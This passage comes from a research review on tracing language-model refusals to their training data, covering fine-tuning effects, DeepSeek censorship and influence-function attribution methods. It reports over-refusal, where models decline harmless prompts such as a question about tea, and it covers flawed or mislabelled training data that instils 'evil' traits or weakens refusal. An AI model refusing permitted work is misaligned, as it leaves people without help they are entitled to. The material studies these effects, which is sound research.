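| GPT-4o | 40 | 35 | Not trained |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 32 | 64 | 20 |

Warm training cut the larger Llama model's refusals from 4.5% of prompts to 0.4%, but raised Mistral Small's from 0.4% to 0.7%. The cold version of Llama refused slightly more often than the original, so neither the conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain the warm version's drop. Qwen's warm version refused more often than its cold one, the opposite of the Llama result.

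Some of the change may be in wording rather than behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", "I do not have" and "as an AI". Their instructions for warm replies encouraged contractions and a friendly voice, so a warm model might write "I don't have enough to go on", which the search would miss. The list also included "I'm sorry, but", so the search could count a good answer as a refusal if a sympathetic model began with that phrase. A human check of a few hundred replies from each version would show how much of the fall from 633 to 50 is real.

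Although Llama refused less often after warm training, the training raised the error rate on the medical questions by an average of 8.6 percentage points across the five models. It hardly affected refusals of openly harmful requests, so Llama seems to have lost a milder kind of caution, such as declining to suggest a diagnosis.

#### Why the same data can have opposite effects

The original models refused between 32 and 708 of the medical prompts, but the warm versions all refused between 35 and 91. All five models learned from the same replies, which may have drawn them towards a similar refusal rate. Llama started far above that rate, and Mistral Small started close to it.

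A simple formula illustrates this. Suppose a model starts with refusal rate s, the examples teach a rate of t, and training moves the model a fraction k of the way from one to the other:

new rate = s + k(t − s)

With invented values of 0.5% for t and 0.9 for k, fine-tuning on the same data would lower Llama 70B's rate from 4.5% to 0.9% and raise Mistral Small's from 0.43% to 0.49%.

The formula fits the medical questions but not every test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, warm training cut Llama 70B's refusals from 184 to 66 and raised Mistral Small's from 94 to 261. The two models switched order instead of converging on a shared rate, so something besides the starting rate must affect how refusals change.

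The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what a model has already learned. One model may have learned medical caution together with a formal tone, so that training it to be less formal also makes it less cautious, while another may have learned the two separately and stay cautious. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Kim and Kim's results contain a milder case of the same thing. After fine-tuning on the same examples with a stock refusal at the start, Llama answered 39% of harmless prompts and Mistral answered 49%. The fine-tuning data explains the differences between rows of their table, but this 10-point difference within a row must come from differences between the base models.

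### Separating a developer's policy from its data

On their project page, Rager and colleagues warn that a model's refusal may be an accidental generalisation from other examples, and that ruling this out requires access to the training data. People often infer a company's policy from its model's refusals, but if DeepSeek-R1-70B declines to discuss Taiwan, that alone doesn't show that DeepSeek intended it to.

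DeepSeek made R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, under the same Chinese rules, but the two models censor very differently. Both build on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* confirms for R1. Yet V3 censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The comparison favours V3, because Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 censors. Still, when they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. The large gap therefore probably reflects differences in later training, and no one could have predicted it from the company's legal duties alone.

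DeepSeek-R1-70B censored only 15 of the 10,030 prompts. A company that wanted its Llama model to avoid the subject could easily have made it censor far more, since 30 training examples among about 1,000 made Qwen censor almost every question about Taiwan. It seems more likely that some of R1's refusals slipped into a dataset meant to teach reasoning. In that case, the refusals reflect a policy for R1 that nobody deliberately applied to the smaller model.

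Refusals can pass from one company's model to another's in the same way. Vicuna, which was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, declines to explain how to kill someone. Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's safeguards, which carried over through the conversations. They also tested MPT-7b-chat, whose training data included conversations in which the assistant often responds to harmful questions with confusion. The model often replied to malicious instructions by saying that it did not understand the question. It was repeating a common reply from its training data, though a user might think it was deliberately pretending not to understand.

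Even a clear policy leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. All seven versions of Kim and Kim's safety answers decline the same 256 requests, but Llama answered between 39% and 80% of harmless prompts depending on which version it was fine-tuned on. A company could write "refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones" in its specification and get any of these results, because the differences come from decisions about wording that its policy staff may never have seen.

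Researchers can check some of this directly with published data. The Allen Institute for AI released the safety examples for Tulu 3, a set of models it built on Llama 3.1. The examples cover 36 topics, from weapons to questions about the assistant's personal preferences. Rager and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version refused requests on at least 30 of these topics. They detected no refusals on the rest, such as requests to share a dream. The model may not have learned to refuse these, or the search may have missed the refusals. A refusal on a topic outside the 36 might be accidental generalisation, but it could also come from Llama's pretraining text.

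If a model's training data is secret, the best available sign that a refusal is accidental is that no plausible policy could require it. When Rager and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-70B skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three, including one about types of tea, a subject no company has a reason to forbid. Refusals about Taiwan are much harder to classify, because a deliberate rule and a few stray training examples can produce the same refusal.

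## Tracing refusals to individual training examples

A few stray training examples may produce the same refusal as a deliberate rule. There can be hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to read closely, so researchers use data attribution to rank them by how much each one contributed to a behaviour. Many attribution methods build on influence functions, an older statistical technique that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

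### What if one example had been left out?

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for each example in a set of 100,000 would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from a single trained model.

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over N examples as small as possible. Suppose we count one example, z, slightly more heavily than the rest. The best weights shift a little, and so does any behaviour f that we can calculate from them, such as the log-probability of a refusal. The influence of z is the rate at which f changes as the extra weight on z grows from zero. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula as

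I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss on this example would rise if that weight increased. Training pushes the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula starts with a minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss over the whole dataset curves. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and z can move them only slightly. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from z into an actual movement of the weights.
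- ∇f(θ) shows how much the behaviour changes as each weight changes. The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists together entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a single number.

Each example normally has a weight of 1/N in the average, so leaving z out changes f by about −I(z)/N.

The smallest possible model has one weight, θ, its predicted rate of refusal. Suppose it has ten training examples, three refusals labelled 1 and seven compliant answers labelled 0, and the loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². The best θ is the mean of the labels, 0.3. The behaviour being measured is θ itself, so ∇f is 1, and for this loss H is also 1. For a refusal, the gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which gives an influence of 0.7. The formula predicts that removing one refusal will change θ by −0.7/10 = −0.07. The actual change is −0.078, because the nine remaining examples include two refusals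 and their mean is 0.222.

| Refusals removed | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.07 | −0.078 |
| Two | −0.14 | −0.175 |
| Three | −0.21 | −0.300 |

The prediction is 10% too small when one refusal is removed, 20% for two and 30% for all three. It is the sum of the separate effects, so it leaves out how each removal increases the influence of the remaining examples.

With real data the error for groups can be much larger, because the model may learn the same thing from many examples. In the Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues, the last 20 of the 30 censored replies raised the censorship rate by only about 0.7 percentage points each. Leaving out any one of the 30 would have changed the rate very little, so even a perfect leave-one-out score would have been close to zero for each reply, although together the replies made the model censor nearly everything.

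### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has about 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with much smaller tables. Another method, TRAK, compresses the gradients first. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop training a language model well before that.

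*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work when several documents contain the same fact. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%.

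Part of the trouble came from the usual training loss. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99% confidence adds very little. Yu and colleagues used a different loss to remove this effect and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. As a result, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

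They tested facts, not refusals, but stock refusals could well have both problems. A fine-tuning set may contain thousands of replies that open with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and by the end of training the model predicts those words with near certainty.

### Two hundred examples and a model that already refused

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) applied attribution directly to refusal. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, and 200 new examples: 100 refusals of harmful requests, taken from Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, and 100 ordinary answers. The scores therefore estimate how the new examples would affect the model, not where its existing refusals came from.

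Habibi and colleagues first built a simple stand-in for the model's decision to refuse. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into more interpretable features, to extract 12,288 features, and kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from these 75 features. Each coefficient shows whether its feature is associated with refusing or complying.

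For each of the 200 examples, they trained the model for one step and calculated how the coefficients would change. A coefficient can change because the model represents the test prompts differently, which they call ΔX, or because its tendency to refuse shifts, which they call ΔY. One feature responded to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Training on refusals and training on ordinary answers altered its activity by about the same amount, but the refusals raised the probability of refusing by more, so their larger effect on its coefficient came through ΔY.

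The examples also had effects that would be hard to guess from reading them. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. But it also made requests about religious groups more likely to count towards refusal, and requests about copyright permission less likely to do so.

These findings describe the linear formula, which approximates the model poorly. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64% to 70% of prompts, depending on the test set. On the set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6%, only 1.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common class.

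Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that mainly affected the wrong features and fine-tuned the model again. The table shows the results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts of refused harmless prompts were calculated from their published rates.

| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
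| All 200 | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Human review gave the largest gain, 4.5 percentage points (nine of 200 prompts) over training on all 200 examples. The result was still slightly below the original model's. Habibi and colleagues did not compare human review with removing the same number of examples at random, and removing refusals of any kind might have reduced over-refusal.

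The jump from 4 to 38 refusals of harmless requests may have had a simpler cause. The researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of all 100 training refusals, and Kim and Kim found that a repeated opening is itself a strong cause of over-refusal. Ranking the refusals against one another would not reveal this effect, because they all shared the opening.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

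An ordinary influence score depends on the exact wording of the model's answer, so it can favour training examples that merely share vocabulary with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions traced the answer to text about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

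Concept Influence measures influence on a trait instead of on the answer. The researchers find a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait, and set f = v · a, where a is the model's activations on a test prompt. The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the revenge answer, the method identified text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues name refusal as a behaviour that would suit this approach, and the refusal direction described earlier could serve as v, but they tested sycophancy and a trait they call "evil". They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, then retrained them without the highest-ranked examples. Filtering with Concept Influence reduced the "evil" trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

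It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, though, about the same as influence functions (1,161 seconds), and neither figure includes estimating the Hessian. A much simpler method, which only measures how far an example's activations point along v, took 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed when the flawed examples were wrong answers to mathematics problems, which don't look "evil".

The simple method did well on real conversations. Training a Qwen base model on all the English conversations in the OpenAssistant collection raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but it also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simple method rated safest gave the same 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. The harm this prevented was small, however, since even the full collection raised the "evil" score by only about 2 points.

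### Do attribution methods agree?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fall into four families, which score training examples by gradients, the model's own activations, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate program, or shared words.

One of their tests used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The only pairs of methods with accuracy consistently above 75% came from the same family, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65% matched a method based on shared words with one based on similar meaning. On general instruction data, accuracy was only 56% between two gradient methods, influence functions and one that adjusts gradients for the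 way the training program updates the weights.

Because the methods disagree, two researchers could each use a respectable one and give quite different accounts of where a refusal came from. Schoenegger and Roth did not remove any examples and retrain, so their results don't show which method is right. Methods can also mislead when they agree. Several grouped safety refusals with examples in which the assistant states its knowledge cutoff, so a search for the source of a refusal could return examples that teach the model to state its limits rather than to decline unsafe requests.

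### Does changing the selected examples change the model?

Attribution is most useful if changing the examples it selects also changes the model. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and used several methods to rank the examples for each of seven behaviours. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing examples at random.

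For most behaviours, including a liberal lean and friendliness towards China, targeted removal of training examples worked little better than random removal. Refusal was the main exception. Training only on coding problems brought out the other behaviours to some degree but did not increase refusal, and adding back the examples ranked highest for refusal restored it. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already learned most of the behaviours in midtraining, as part of its assistant character, while fine-tuning taught it to refuse. If so, refusals will be much easier to trace to fine-tuning data than the side a model takes on an issue.

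They also checked the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, where they knew which half caused the misalignment. A model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing half the examples at random cut this to 13.9%, and removing the half that EK-FAC ranked highest cut it to 12.2%. Filtering with a simple classifier on the model's activations cut it to 2.7%, and filtering with a language model that just read the examples cut it to zero. Reading works well when the harmful examples look harmful, but it would probably miss a harmless-looking example with an unexpected effect.

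#### Deleting an answer or rewriting it

Luo and colleagues asked whether deletion is the wrong way to use influence scores. For their refusal test, they used influence functions to choose OLMo 2 7B fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen refusal. They deleted these examples, counted them twice, or rewrote only their answers, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples. In their main experiments, on unanswerable questions, they changed 2.5% of the data.

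Before any change, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench and 0.792 on harmful requests from a second test, WildJailbreak. Higher scores are safer.

| Change | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
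| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Contrary to expectation, deleting the selected examples did not weaken refusal more than deleting random ones, and counting them twice did not strengthen it. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects, mostly in the intended direction. Selecting the examples clearly helped in some cases, but when the new answers complied with the requests, rewriting random examples weakened refusal on WildJailbreak almost as much as rewriting selected ones.

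Rewriting answers as refusals also cut the model's score on harmless XSTest prompts from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. But rewriting the same examples as compliant answers produced the same score, so over-refusal may not be the whole explanation.

Replacing training answers can remove a behavior when deleting them doesn't. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a Gemini 3 Flash base model trained on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The trained model's answers often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with ones from Olmo's training data removed the doubt. The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to teach the habit unless other examples taught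 the opposite.

#### A loss of refusal traced to mislabelled pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report a more successful case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused almost all of 120 harmful prompts that shared a particular format. After preference training, it complied 7.6% of the time. The only data used between these two checkpoints was 378,341 preference pairs, so the change must have come from those pairs or from how the model learned from them.

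Xiao and Aranguri represented the change as a direction in the model's activations, from refusals towards compliant answers. They also computed a direction for each preference pair, from the rejected answer towards the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, because the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had decided to make Olmo less strict, since twenty language models had written the answers and GPT-4o had graded them.

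The researchers then retrained the model on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, cut compliance from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top pairs instead cut compliance to 1.7%. Swapping them in 30,000 random pairs cut it to 5.0%, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the drop from swapping.

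The best method depended on how many pairs the researchers removed. When they removed 3,000, a gradient-based method and a language model that rated toxicity both did better than the activation method. The activation method did best only when they removed 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the activation method, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the language model.

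### What attribution needs, and what outsiders can do

Gradient-based attribution needs the model's weights and its training examples. Some methods also need checkpoints saved during training, and Xiao and Aranguri's method needs the model from before preference training. They chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model whose developers had released the data and checkpoints needed for the retraining test. Outsiders can download the weights of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models but not their complete training data, and they have access to neither for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

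If outsiders have the data but not the weights, they can train a substitute model on the data and calculate scores from it. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They used the scores to predict how a target model would behave after training on each of 50 random subsets of its data, then compared the predictions with the actual results. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the correlation was 0.169 when the substitute had the same design and size as the target, 0.165 when it was two-thirds the size, and 0.104 when it was 3% of the size.

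In an image-recognition test, the substitute model's design mattered more than its size. A quarter-size version of the target model gave a correlation of 0.28, while a larger model with a different design gave 0.10. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. These results suggest that it would be hard to study a commercial chatbot's training data through its answers alone.

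Zhang and colleagues assume that the training data is known, since without it there are no examples to rank. Researchers without the data can still look for traces of particular text, as Waight and colleagues did with state media slogans, or compare stock refusal sentences across models. With an open-weight model, they can also write likely examples and measure how training on them changes the model. If training on 30 invented refusals about Taiwan reproduces a model's behaviour, similar examples could have caused it, but that doesn't prove the developer used any.

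### Why retraining is still the check

Even with full access to GPT-2 and its data, the scores only weakly predicted the results of retraining (a correlation of 0.169). Luo and colleagues, and Rosser and Lee, also found high-ranked examples whose removal made little difference. Scores are therefore best used to choose which examples to test. The test should compare those examples with a random group of the same size, preferably over several training runs, because small differences can arise by chance.

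Attribution can't explain on its own why two models differ, because it ranks the examples in one model's training data but doesn't show what the other model would have learned from them. A researcher could use the scores to choose examples that seem to make model A refuse, add them to model B's data and train B again. If B then refused the same questions, those examples would explain at least part of the difference. The ranking might cost as little as $30, but the researcher would also have to pay for the training runs and obtain both companies' data.
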